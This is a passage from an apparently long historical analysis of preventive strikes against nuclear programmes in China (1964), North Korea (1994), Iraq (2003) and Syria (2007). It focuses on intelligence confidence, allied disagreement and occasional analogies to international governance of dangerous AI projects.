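Bundy was still attracted to using force. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, he scrawled "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. Burr and Richelson, who give the words slightly differently, are not sure whether he supported an attack or only further study of the idea. He certainly thought the State Department was playing down the political consequences of a Chinese bomb.

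### September and October 1964

In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur, in western China. On 15 September Bundy, Rusk, the defence secretary Robert McNamara and the CIA director John McCone agreed that letting the test happen would be better than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the possibility of bombing the sites if the United States was already fighting China, and of acting jointly with the Soviet Union, perhaps even in a preventive attack. President Lyndon Johnson approved these conclusions the same day.

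Bundy approached Dobrynin again on 25 September. Dobrynin blamed the Soviet quarrel with China on Mao's "personal megalomania", but seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted. He said the bomb would have no importance against either the Soviet Union or the United States, and that its psychological effect in Asia did not matter to his government.

Burr and Richelson write that this answer effectively settled the argument over direct action. But the president's advisers had already ruled out acting alone ten days earlier, so Dobrynin's answer ruled out only joint action. Lyndon Johnson was also cautious because he wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam and was weeks away from an election in which he was running as the peace candidate. The CIA cancelled a spy flight over Lop Nur that October, mainly because of the risk of an incident before the vote, according to a telegram cited in a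 State Department documentary history.

American intelligence misjudged both the timing of China's test and the fuel in the bomb. In August analysts had predicted that China would not test before 1965, because they believed it was short of plutonium. On 15 October CIA scientists revised this, saying that a test could come at any time, probably within six to eight months. China tested its bomb the next day. Debris from the explosion showed that the bomb had used uranium. A commando raid on Baotou alone would have wrecked a fuel plant and left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou running.

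### What China did with the bomb

On the day of the test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise is easy to make, but in the following years China did not launch the onslaught on its neighbours that some Americans had feared. Burr and Richelson judge that the cautious forecasts proved far more accurate than those of Kennedy and Bundy. The State Department study had expected "relatively low-level border wars" to continue, and Chinese and Soviet troops did fight on their border in 1969.

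The forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons are harder to score. After the test, intelligence reports suggested that the leaders of India and Japan were considering their own nuclear weapons programmes. India exploded a device in 1974, though China was only one of its reasons, and Japan has never built a bomb. Washington became less alarmed while the Chinese arsenal grew. Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, believed that China's nuclear potential called for a new approach rather than preventive action, and the bomb may have hastened the reconciliation between the United States and China.

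By then the Soviet leaders were the ones who were afraid. In August 1969, during the border fighting, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear installations. Harriman had taken a similar question to Moscow six years earlier. Burr and Richelson do not settle whether Moscow intended to strike, and they note one historian's argument that Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting a strike. No attack followed. Both superpowers had considered destroying China's nuclear programme, but at different times, each when its relations with China were at their worst.

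### The fuel at Yongbyon

North Korea's nuclear programme reached a crisis in the spring of 1994, when engineers at Yongbyon began to unload the spent fuel from a small reactor. William Perry, who was the American defence secretary during the crisis, said in Frontline's *William Perry* (2003) that the fuel held enough plutonium for about five or six bombs.

Unloading the fuel also threatened to destroy evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, wanted to analyse the rods to check whether North Korea had made more plutonium in the past than it had declared. Daniel Poneman's *Principals' Committee Meeting on North Korea* (1994) briefed the White House for a meeting on 20 May. There, President Clinton's senior advisers agreed to offer the North Koreans further talks on 1 June, provided that the IAEA did not find that North Korea had diverted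 more material or made the historical analysis impossible. That condition was not met. By 3 June the IAEA had reported that the continuity of its safeguards was broken, and Clinton was telephoning the Russian and South Korean presidents about the crisis, as the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the President's Telephone Conversations* (1994) records. The United States was now seeking sanctions in the Security Council.

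American intelligence thought it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or possibly two nuclear weapons. "We didn't know," Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, recalled in the Washington Examiner's *History lesson*. Any plutonium that North Korea had already extracted could have been somewhere other than Yongbyon, so bombing the site could have prevented the next five or six bombs but could not have guaranteed that North Korea had none.

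Perry still ordered a plan for a strike. Ashton Carter, who worked on it at the Pentagon, explained in Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) that the planners were confident they could collapse the reactor and entomb the plutonium with conventional precision weapons. They had none of the doubts about targets that Robert Johnson had raised in 1964, but they were concerned about how North Korea would respond. Carter told PBS that the strike would have been surgical but its larger consequences "far from surgical", because North Korea had a million soldiers at the border and thousands of artillery pieces trained on Seoul.

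American commanders expected to win the war that might follow. General Gary Luck, the commander in Korea, advised that a North Korean bomb or two might "add to the carnage" but would not save the North from defeat. According to PBS NewsHour's *20 years later, commemorating war averted*, as many as a million people could have died, many of them South Koreans.

### The ally within artillery range

South Korea's leaders already understood the threat from the North. When Perry visited Seoul in April 1994, the defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, agreed that the two countries had to strengthen their deterrent. But Rhee said that another war would leave South Korea "totally wiped out" and would be a hundred times worse than the Korean War of the 1950s, which he said had caused two million casualties. Perry replied that the United States would not start a war but should not invite one by being weak.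 An American cable published by the National Security Archive (2014) records the exchange.

Sanctions were meant to be safer than a strike, but North Korea said it would treat them as an act of war and threatened to turn Seoul into a sea of flames. South Korea would have been exposed to retaliation even without an American strike. When Clinton and the South Korean president, Kim Young-sam, met the press in November 1993, a reporter's question assumed that neither China nor Japan wanted sanctions (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Kim Yong-sam of South Korea*, 1993). China could have vetoed them in the Security Council. Japan was worried enough about war that it was preparing to evacuate its citizens from South Korea, according to press reports recalled in *North Korea's Nuclear Program Summoned by the Iran War* (Lee, 2026).

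In May 2000 Kim Young-sam claimed to have stopped an American attack. He said that preparations to evacuate Americans had alarmed him, and that he had told the American ambassador, James Laney, that he would not move a single one of South Korea's 650,000 soldiers if the bombing of Yongbyon led to war. He said he then argued with Clinton by telephone for 32 minutes, until Clinton relented. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 May 2000* (2000) summarises his version.

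The threat to withhold troops was serious because American war plans relied on the South Korean army. It was perhaps not fully believable, since Kim could hardly have kept his soldiers out of the fighting if North Korean guns had opened fire on Seoul. But Clinton could not have counted on South Korean help with a strike, or on the alliance surviving one.

### How close was a strike?

Kim's accounts conflict. In a radio interview reported in *US Planned Attack on Yongbyon in 1994* (Na, 2009), he said that 33 destroyers and two aircraft carriers had been waiting for the order to bomb. At a news conference described in Fox News' *Clinton and Former South Korean President Argued Over Attacking North*, he spoke of one carrier and seven other warships, and of calls that sometimes lasted more than 40 minutes. He did not say when the calls took place. Kim was an old man who could easily have misremembered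 the number of ships, and the quarrel itself may well have happened. The declassified record of a call on 22 June is cordial, but the worst of the crisis had passed by then, so the record is weak evidence of what the two presidents said earlier.

Perry remembered things differently. He told Frontline that the administration was willing to risk a war but not to start one, and that it had set the plan for a strike "off to the side" because North Korea would quite likely have responded with military action, possibly an invasion. By his account, Clinton was deciding in June how many more troops to send to South Korea before sanctions began. If he is right, Kim was arguing against an attack that the Pentagon had already put aside for much the same reason that Kim opposed it.

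Even so, Perry and Ashton Carter wrote in the Belfer Center's *Crisis Last Time* that the United States came to the "brink of war" that June. War could have begun without a strike on Yongbyon. Perry wanted the American reinforcements because they would greatly reduce casualties if war came, but the Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* argues that they would probably have led North Korea to mobilise, risking a war that neither side intended. South Korea would have suffered most from a miscalculation in either direction.

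### The freeze and the road to 2006

Former president Jimmy Carter ended the crisis by going to Pyongyang as a private citizen, with Clinton's permission. Carter (2002) later explained that he went because he thought severe damage to Seoul was almost inevitable if war broke out. On 16 June, while Perry was briefing Clinton on the reinforcements, Carter telephoned to say that Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, was ready to freeze the programme. North Korea confirmed the freeze six days later, according to Clinton's *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters on North Korea* (1994).

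The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea would stop all activity at Yongbyon, with IAEA inspectors monitoring the freeze, and eventually dismantle the site. In return, the United States, South Korea and Japan would build it two light-water reactors, whose material is harder to divert for bombs, and supply heavy fuel oil in the meantime.

South Korea now worried less about being drawn into a war and more about being abandoned. By August, American intelligence was reporting that Kim Young-sam wanted to slow the improvement in relations between Washington and Pyongyang. A State Department memo that November, also among the National Security Archive's documents, describes South Korean fears that the United States would become friendly with the North at the South's expense. It also mentions the cost of the reactors, of which Seoul was to pay the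 largest share, around $3 billion. South Korea, the ally that had most wanted to avoid a war, ended up paying the most for the settlement despite having little control over the talks.

The freeze on plutonium lasted about eight years, but neither side fully kept the bargain. Perry said the Clinton administration gave up on the promised peace agreement and diplomatic relations because Congress was so hostile. North Korea, meanwhile, secretly began to enrich uranium. Pollack's *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* describes how the United States stopped the oil shipments after the enrichment programme came to light in October 2002, and how both countries had abandoned their commitments by the end of the year. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

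Critics of restraint had begun complaining long before North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. Five days after Carter's call, Senator Alfonse D'Amato's *President Clinton's Korea Policy* (1994) deplored the "abrupt collapse of a major U.S. international effort" through a former president's intervention. The Heritage Foundation's *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes* made a similar complaint about the suspended threat of sanctions. For these critics, the 2006 test was the natural result of the United States giving up its pressure when North Korea had at most a bomb or two.

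Supporters of restraint point out that war was avoided. The Cato Institute's *Laying South Korea's Kim Young-sam to Rest* credits Kim with perhaps preventing a second Korean War, and the Arms Control Association argues that three years of coercion had failed before cooperation worked. Yongbyon also produced no new plutonium for eight years, which is a respectable result. Robert Johnson had expected bombing to delay China's programme by only four or five years, although the two programmes were too different for a close comparison.

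Nobody knows what would have happened after a strike or under sanctions, so the case cannot settle this argument. Perry said that almost nobody in Congress wanted a war, and that the fiercest opponents of the deal hoped economic pressure would bring down the regime. He and most of the Korea experts he consulted thought this would not work. The secret enrichment is the best evidence that North Korea never meant to give up nuclear weapons altogether, but it does not show that a war in 1994 would have been better, least of all for people in Seoul.

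### Refusal by a rival and by an exposed ally

Better intelligence would probably not have persuaded Khrushchev or Kim Young-sam. Soviet experts had helped to design part of the Chinese programme, and Khrushchev may have known more about it than Kennedy did. He disagreed with Kennedy, or said he did, about what China would do with a bomb, and he had little reason to trust a government that was offering West Germany a role in nuclear decisions. Such a rival might agree if the proposer makes a concession, or if the rival becomes frightened for its own reasons, as the Soviet Union did in 1969. Proposals for an American-Chinese pact on superintelligence depend on overcoming similar distrust.

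South Korea's leaders trusted the United States more and shared its fear of the North. They objected because the retaliation would fall on them. In terms of the belief threshold, an exposed ally can be certain of the danger and still refuse, if acting would do more harm than it could hope to prevent. Stronger intelligence would not have reduced the threat from the artillery within range of Seoul. The United States could try to make a war less destructive for its ally, but in June 1994 that meant sending more troops, which North Korea might have taken as preparation for an attack.

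## Iraq in 2003: a coalition divided over unverified weapons

In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq with Britain and a few smaller partners, having held back from preventive attacks on China and North Korea. It aimed to end chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes that Iraq, as it turned out, no longer had. France and Germany opposed the war, although both suspected that Iraq had kept some banned weapons.

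Iraq had given other governments grounds for suspicion. It had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to disarm under inspection, and the inspectors uncovered a nuclear programme far larger than any intelligence service had detected. They left in 1998, after Iraq blocked their work, and for the next four years outsiders had little reliable information about its weapons.

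### The October 2002 estimate

In September 2002, during Washington's debate about going to war, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies. The agencies had never written one devoted to Iraq's weapons, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a later Senate committee report. They finished this one in about three weeks. The estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), concluded in its key judgements that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it.

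In its *Case Study* of Iraq, the presidential WMD Commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb explained that all but one of the agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though they disagreed about which evidence supported this. Most thought Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes were compelling evidence that it was building centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets. It still believed Iraq was rebuilding its programme, partly because of reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, to which the other agencies gave little weight. The State Department's intelligence bureau, the one dissenter, rejected the argument about the tubes and saw at most a limited nuclear effort.

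The public learned much less about these doubts. The version released that October omitted the State Department's dissent, among other passages, as the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* shows.

The case for war was preventive. According to Dawn, the CIA warned the Senate in a letter that autumn that the likelihood of Saddam Hussein using his weapons "grows as his arsenal builds", though it did not predict an early Iraqi attack on the United States.

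### One resolution with two readings

President George W. Bush took the matter to the United Nations in September 2002, partly to satisfy the British prime minister, Tony Blair. France wanted the Security Council to send inspectors first and decide about force later if Iraq obstructed them. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, called this "a very dangerous idea" because it would give France and Russia a veto over military action. His advice appears in *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002*, part of the report of Britain's official Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot.

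After eight weeks of negotiation, the Council adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November by 15 votes to 0. It declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it a final opportunity to comply, and strengthened the inspectors' powers. If the inspectors reported further violations, the Council would meet at once to "consider" the situation. The resolution also warned that Iraq would face "serious consequences" if it continued to disobey.

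The resolution did not settle who could decide to use force. Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, sets out both readings. Britain argued that the Council had authorised force against Iraq in 1990 and only suspended that authority in the 1991 ceasefire, so a material breach revived it. The Council had promised only to "consider" a new breach, and members had rejected wording that would have required a decision. Opponents replied that the ceasefire had ended the earlier authority. They also pointed out that the resolution omitted the phrase "all necessary means", which the Council usually used to authorise force.

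The record of the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002) shows that the ambassadors differed over the use of force as soon as they had voted. John Negroponte, for the United States, said the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" but did not stop any state from enforcing the Council's earlier demands if the Council failed to act. France's Jean-David Levitte welcomed the removal of "all ambiguity" about the automatic use of force. Mexico's ambassador understood that force would need the Council's explicit agreement. The British ambassador, Sir Jeremy Greenstock, said only that Britain would expect the Council "to meet its responsibilities". The Iraq Inquiry attributes this vagueness to the need to secure consensus.

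Byers argues that the members made the text ambiguous on purpose. The ambiguity let opponents of war delay it and perhaps prevent it, and it gave the United States and Britain a plausible legal case. Byers also argues that if war was coming anyway, an ambiguous text would damage international law's general rules on force less than open defiance would.

The compromise got inspectors back into Iraq, which a more explicit text might not have done. But it postponed the argument until an American army was waiting in the desert. In March 2003 Blair told his cabinet that France was contradicting the Council's earlier view that military action would follow if Iraq did not fully cooperate. The Council had never agreed on that, and British negotiators had helped write the ambiguous text. States that threatened "serious consequences" for a dangerous AI project without saying who would judge the danger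 could expect a similar dispute.

### How the evidence travelled

American analysts could examine samples of the aluminium tubes from a shipment that foreign authorities had seized in 2001. The tubes matched the size and material of those that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996 as rocket parts. The CIA dismissed the rocket explanation as a probable cover story. It had become more confident because the US Army's experts on conventional weapons wrongly judged that the tubes were poor choices for rockets.

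America's two main military partners were less sure. British intelligence thought that Iraq could adapt the tubes for centrifuges but had no definitive evidence that it meant to. The WMD Commission quotes a description of the Australian assessors' views as "inconsistent and changeable". Both countries joined the invasion, so their participation is a poor guide to how convincing they found this evidence.

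The claim about biological weapons rested mainly on one man, whom American officials never properly questioned. From early 2000, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named "Curveball", told the country's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories. The BND sent its account of his interviews to the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which distributed about 100 reports without trying to vet him. Its officers did not try because they saw themselves as a "conduit" and left the vetting to analysts.

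The Germans said that Curveball would refuse to speak to Americans and knew no English, but an American officer who met him in May 2000 found that he spoke excellent English and seemed hungover. In 2001, two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the path his trucks supposedly used. CIA analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them, thereby treating evidence against the programme as evidence of concealment.

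The strongest warning about Curveball came in the autumn of 2002, when, according to a later account by a CIA division chief, a German representative at a lunch called him "crazy" and possibly a fabricator. The representative added that the BND would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment. In December the BND again refused the Americans direct access to Curveball, but let them use his information publicly if they protected him as a source. Some CIA officers argued that month that nobody should rely on Curveball, but an analyst who found his technical detail convincing won the argument. The division chief said he also warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, shortly before the claim went to the United Nations. McLaughlin did not remember any such warning.

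On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented the case against Iraq to the Security Council. He said four sources had described the mobile factories, but most of the reporting came from one of them, Curveball, and the other three had supplied only one report each. The CIA had judged one of those three a fabricator almost a year before the speech, and another withdrew his story in October 2003. Nobody had told Powell about the fabricator or about the doubts over Curveball.

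Germany held the Council's presidency that month, so its foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, chaired the meeting. His government opposed the war, but German intelligence had supplied the main witness in the case for it.

### Europe, NATO and Turkey

European governments were already taking sides. On 30 January the leaders of eight countries, including Britain, Spain, Italy and Poland, published a letter supporting the United States. On the day of Powell's presentation, ten central and eastern European governments issued another, which called his evidence compelling, though its drafters had finished the text before he spoke. All ten countries hoped to join NATO or were waiting for the US Senate to approve their membership, and they had good reason to fear abandonment if they disappointed Washington. The French president, Jacques Chirac, said the ten had missed a good opportunity to keep quiet.

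NATO also split over whether to plan for the defence of Turkey, which borders Iraq. In January the United States asked the alliance for plans to provide Turkey with surveillance aircraft, Patriot anti-missile batteries and protection against chemical attack. France, Germany and Belgium did not dispute the duty to defend Turkey but argued that planning for a war would imply that diplomacy had failed. On 10 February they formally blocked the request. Turkey then asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member can invoke when it feels threatened.

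Six days later the allies moved the question to NATO's Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat because it had left the alliance's integrated military command in 1966. Germany and Belgium dropped their objections, and Turkey got its aircraft and missiles. This worked because NATO happened to have a suitable body without France in it, but the dispute had already shown that allies could delay even defensive help if they thought it would draw them towards a war.

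Turkey was divided too. On 1 March its parliament voted on whether to let some 62,000 American troops open a northern front from Turkish soil. The motion received 264 votes to 250, but 19 abstentions left it three short of the required majority of those present. The United States had offered about $6 billion in grants, plus large loans. Most Turks opposed the war, and many politicians feared that it would produce a Kurdish state across the border. Theory suggests that an exposed partner should want payment and missile defences, and here they were very nearly enough. The American division meant for the northern front had to go to Kuwait instead and missed the start of the war.

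### The inspectors ask for months

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. Hans Blix led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei led the IAEA's inspections. On 7 December Iraq submitted a declaration of its programmes that answered few of the outstanding questions. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), the United States then concluded, "before the inspectors had properly begun their task", that Saddam Hussein would not take his final opportunity.

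Straw was less certain. On 30 December he told Powell that they should prepare a "plan B" and postpone military action, since inspections and the threat of force were containing Iraq. Blair disagreed. On 31 January Bush told Blair that the war could begin around 10 March.

On 7 March the inspectors gave the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003) a mixed report. Blix said that Iraq had not given the immediate cooperation the Council demanded, but had done much more since late January. It had so far destroyed 34 of its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which exceeded the permitted range. His teams had looked for mobile laboratories and found some used to test food. Blix wanted better information about where to look more than he wanted extra inspectors. He said that resolving the main remaining questions would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

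ElBaradei went further, reporting that after 218 inspections at 141 sites in just over three months, his agency had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The inspectors had also answered two of the main nuclear allegations. They had traced the history of the aluminium tubes through Iraqi design papers and purchase records, and concluded that Iraq had probably wanted them for rockets. They had found that the documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were "not authentic".

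### The second resolution

Bush agreed to seek a second resolution mainly to help Blair, who needed Parliament's approval for war. On 24 February, the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a Council resolution declaring that Iraq had missed its last chance. France, Germany and Russia called for tougher inspections instead. A revised draft on 7 March gave Iraq ten days to show full cooperation, and Britain later suggested six tests and a short extension.

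Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan were undecided. On 10 March Powell counted seven solid votes, two short of the nine required. That evening Chirac said in an interview that France would vote no "regardless of the circumstances", because at that point it saw no grounds for war. He also said that war would become inevitable if the inspectors reported that they could not guarantee Iraq's disarmament. British ministers blamed France for making agreement impossible. Chirac's threat probably did discourage the undecided governments, but Greenstock was reporting that the British tests had attracted no support and that the draft had no chance of adoption. On 14 March Chirac told Blair that France would consider shortening the 120 days it had in mind for inspections, but by then the United States would not wait even a few more weeks.

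France had reportedly advised Washington not to ask for a second resolution. Byers cites a *Financial Times* account in which Levitte told an American official that the legality of a war would be unclear without one, but that the war would clearly be illegal if the United States asked for one and failed. The sponsors withdrew the draft on 17 March, and the inspectors left Iraq the next day. Blix recalled in April that he had presented his programme for the remaining work on 19 March (Blix (2003), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*). The invasion began within hours of that presentation.

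### Facts or costs?

The governments agreed on more of the facts than their quarrel suggests. Fischer told the Council on 7 March that everyone wanted to eliminate the threat from Iraqi weapons and differed only on strategy. Chirac told *Time* in February that Iraq probably had banned weapons, though not nuclear ones, but that he did not consider it a clear danger to the region while inspectors were there. When Blair told Blix that even French and German intelligence were sure about the weapons, Blix answered that they seemed unsure about the mobile factories. He added that it would be "paradoxical and absurd" for 250,000 men to invade Iraq and find very little.

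The factual disagreement over Iraq's nuclear programme mattered because a nuclear weapon would have changed the balance of power in a way that old chemical shells could not. Still, few governments changed their positions in response to new facts. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had ruled out German participation during his 2002 election campaign, before inspections resumed. The United States went to war twelve days after ElBaradei rejected its nuclear evidence. Chirac might have changed his mind if the inspectors had reported failure, but the British ambassador in Paris warned London not to take French statements at face value.

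The allies disagreed much more about the harm that war or inaction would do. After the attacks of September 2001, American leaders thought it very dangerous to leave a hostile dictator with such weapons. Fischer expected a war to destabilise the region and strengthen terrorism. France could wait at little risk because the inspectors were limiting what Iraq could do, while the United States had an army in the Gulf that it could not keep there indefinitely. Blair also worried about leaving Washington to act alone.

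### What the investigators found

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq had apparently destroyed its undeclared biological weapons soon after the Gulf War, and the group found no significant stockpiles of chemical weapons. Two captured trailers that the CIA had identified as probable biological factories were almost certainly for making hydrogen, and the tubes were for rockets. But Saddam Hussein remained interested in reviving the nuclear programme once sanctions ended. According to The Irish Times' *Chilcot report*, the Chilcot inquiry's view was that Blair's later emphasis on such intentions did not match the case he had made before the war.

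Some partners left as the violence grew and no weapons appeared. Spain elected a new government in March 2004, three days after bombings in Madrid killed more than 190 people, and withdrew its 1,300 troops that spring. Honduras and the Dominican Republic followed. The Philippines left in July to save a hostage. Poland stayed until 2008, although its president complained in 2004 that his country had been misled about the weapons. The coalition's members had joined for the sake of their relations with Washington, and it could evidently continue without its stated purpose, at least for a while.

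### Did the decision come first?

The Silberman-Robb commission blamed the intelligence agencies for letting a reasonable suspicion harden into a presumption, until they demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the government's public dossier had treated the intelligence as stronger than it was. The Iraq Inquiry described an "ingrained belief" among British officials that Iraq had kept some chemical and biological capability.

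None of this explains the timing of the war. The Chilcot inquiry found that Bush decided at the end of 2001 to pursue regime change, months before anyone requested the October estimate. British intelligence was more worried about nuclear and missile proliferation by Iran, North Korea and Libya than by Iraq. The American military timetable was moving faster than the inspections, and Blair said in January 2003 that non-cooperation would justify war even if nobody found a weapon. The inquiry concluded that in March 2003 war was "not a last resort". The American commission's finding on political pressure does not rebut this, because its mandate did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence.

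Washington probably decided on war first, but it needed the bad intelligence to win support. British legal advice ruled out regime change as an aim, so Blair's case depended on the weapons, and he seems to have believed they existed. Without that belief, he would have struggled to get a majority in Parliament. With better intelligence in 2002, the United States might therefore have lost its most important partner, though by March 2003 it was too late for the inspectors' findings to have that effect. The intelligence failure also affected later decisions, and it made the United States more cautious over Syria in 2007.

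### What Iraq could have proved

Defenders of the intelligence agencies reply that Iraq had made certainty impossible. It had lied for years, and in 1991 it had secretly destroyed many of its weapons without inspectors present to confirm it. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of these decisions. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he also wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. On this view, the invasion was the kind of mistake that a rational government can make under the theory of preventive war.

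The Silberman-Robb commission accepted part of this. It did not blame the agencies for suspecting Iraq, and it thought doubts would have lingered even if the agencies had recruited one of those advisers. But it thought they should have admitted how little they knew.

Iraq's secrecy also hindered the inspectors more in some areas than in others. They could check a nuclear allegation against factories, purchase records and engineering drawings. Claims about anthrax were harder to check. Iraq offered to measure how much it had poured into the ground in 1991, but Blix warned that the results would be open to interpretation, and they could not have shown how much Iraq had originally made. A government that claimed to have deleted a dangerous AI model would have a similar problem, since it could hardly prove that nobody had kept a copy. Waiting a few more months in 2003 would probably have strengthened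 the finding that Iraq had no nuclear programme, while leaving some doubt about the anthrax. The Council's members would then have had to decide whether that doubt justified a war.

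## Syria in 2007: two allies with the same evidence and different decisions

In the spring of 2007 Israel gave the United States photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Both governments concluded that Syria was secretly building a nuclear reactor there. Israel asked President George W. Bush to destroy it. He declined, and on 6 September Israeli aircraft bombed the building. Syria did not retaliate, and the two allies stayed on good terms.

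American analysts had suspected since about 2001 that North Korean nuclear specialists were working with Syria, but did not know where. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of a press briefing by unnamed officials, describes how they narrowed the search. Information from 2005 pointed to the region, and satellite pictures then showed a large building there. Nobody could work out its purpose because false walls and a false roof hid its shape. Several dozen photographs taken on the ground during construction showed what it was. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite pictures. Inside was a reactor vessel much like the one at Yongbyon in North Korea.

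According to David Makovsky's history of the affair, posted by the Washington Institute, Israel's defence minister gave the news to his American counterpart, Robert Gates, on 18 April. Meir Dagan, head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, took the photographs to the CIA director, Michael Hayden, and to the White House.

### High confidence in a reactor, low confidence in a weapons programme

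The intelligence agencies told Bush they had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for years. They had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this reactor. They also concluded, with low confidence, that its purpose was to make fuel for nuclear weapons.

The rating was low because analysts had not found other things a weapons program needs. A reactor of this type burns natural uranium and produces plutonium, but the plutonium stays in the used fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Someone then has to design and build a weapon. The Americans knew of no reprocessing plant near al-Kibar, no source of fuel and no weapons work. Katz adds in *Book excerpt* that the CIA could not find a team of weapons designers.

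The "low confidence" rating described how much physical evidence supported the agencies' belief in a weapons programme. It did not mean that they thought one unlikely. The officials at the briefing said they believed the reactor was for weapons, since it had no power lines and was poorly suited to research. This distinction was easy to miss, and the public statements did not make it clearer. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued on the day of the briefing, said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes and left out the low rating, at least in its opening summary.

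The agencies were trying to avoid another failure like the one over Iraqi weapons. That failure also limited what Bush felt able to do, according to an essay from Brookings, a Washington research institute. Hayden gave the evidence to a group of analysts and told them to argue that the building was not a reactor, as Zenko recounts in *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*. But Bush had also restricted access to the intelligence to prevent leaks, which kept out people who might have helped to interpret it. Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush’s Decision on Al Kibar* (2011) raises this problem, along with the possibility that the missing plants existed but the agencies had not found them. It also draws on reporting by the journalist Bob Woodward that Hayden had framed his briefing to discourage a strike, which would make the low rating partly policy advice.

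### Rice's plan and Olmert's answer

Vice President Dick Cheney was the only one of Bush's senior advisers who wanted the United States to bomb the reactor, according to deputy national security adviser Elliott Abrams, as relayed in Power Line's *Bombing the Syrian reactor* (2013). Cheney thought a strike would restore American deterrence and show that Washington was serious about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Gates opposed any strike and wanted to warn Israel against one. Abrams preferred an Israeli attack, because he thought Israel needed to rebuild its deterrence after its 2006 war in Lebanon.

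Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, proposed that the United States reveal the reactor to the IAEA, demand immediate inspections and insist that Syria stop work. If Syria refused, the United States would go to the Security Council. The news digest Daily Alert, citing Abrams's account, reports that Bush chose this diplomatic plan. He telephoned the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, on 13 July to explain it. An official said in 2008 that the administration had considered backing its diplomacy with a threat of force, so the plan did not rule out a later strike.

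Bush explained his decision in his memoir, writing that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would "say it's a weapons program" (quoted in the Moon of Alabama blog post *Some New Bits On The Syrian Al-Kibar “Reactor”*, 2013). The agencies had said so, but only with low confidence, which Bush considered insufficient.

Olmert called the plan unacceptable. In a 2012 talk quoted by Daily Alert, Abrams recalled that from then on the Israelis would share no plans, and that "Israel would let us know afterward". Israel also had to act before Syria loaded the reactor with fuel, because bombing it after that could spread radioactive material into the Euphrates, according to a Hudson Institute review of Yaakov Katz's *Shadow Strike*. By early August the Syrians had finished the cooling pipes, and American analysts could see nothing left to build. The analysts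 thought weeks or months of testing were still likely, but had to assume that the reactor might start at any time. President Bashar al-Assad would have learned from inspections that the reactor had been discovered, and he could have used the delay to load the fuel.

The two governments had seen the same photographs and probably held similar views on how likely a weapons programme was, but they differed over how much proof an attack required. Israel considered a hostile neighbour with a plutonium reactor an existential threat already, so waiting for evidence of a weapons workshop looked far more dangerous than bombing a reactor that might have had some other purpose. A Syrian bomb was less of a threat to the United States, which also had more to lose from a mistaken attack because its army was already fighting in neighbouring Iraq, in a war it had justified with faulty intelligence. Israel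 therefore had the lower belief threshold, even though it was the ally within range of Syrian missiles.

That is surprising, because South Korea had been in a similar position in 1994 and had opposed a strike. One explanation is that Israel expected to escape retaliation. Hayden told Ynet, an Israeli news site, that CIA analysts had expected Assad to go to war, while Dagan had predicted that he would not. According to the Jewish Journal, Israel had asked psychologists how Assad would respond. So the allies disagreed about Assad's likely response, though not about the reactor itself.

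### A strike nobody claimed

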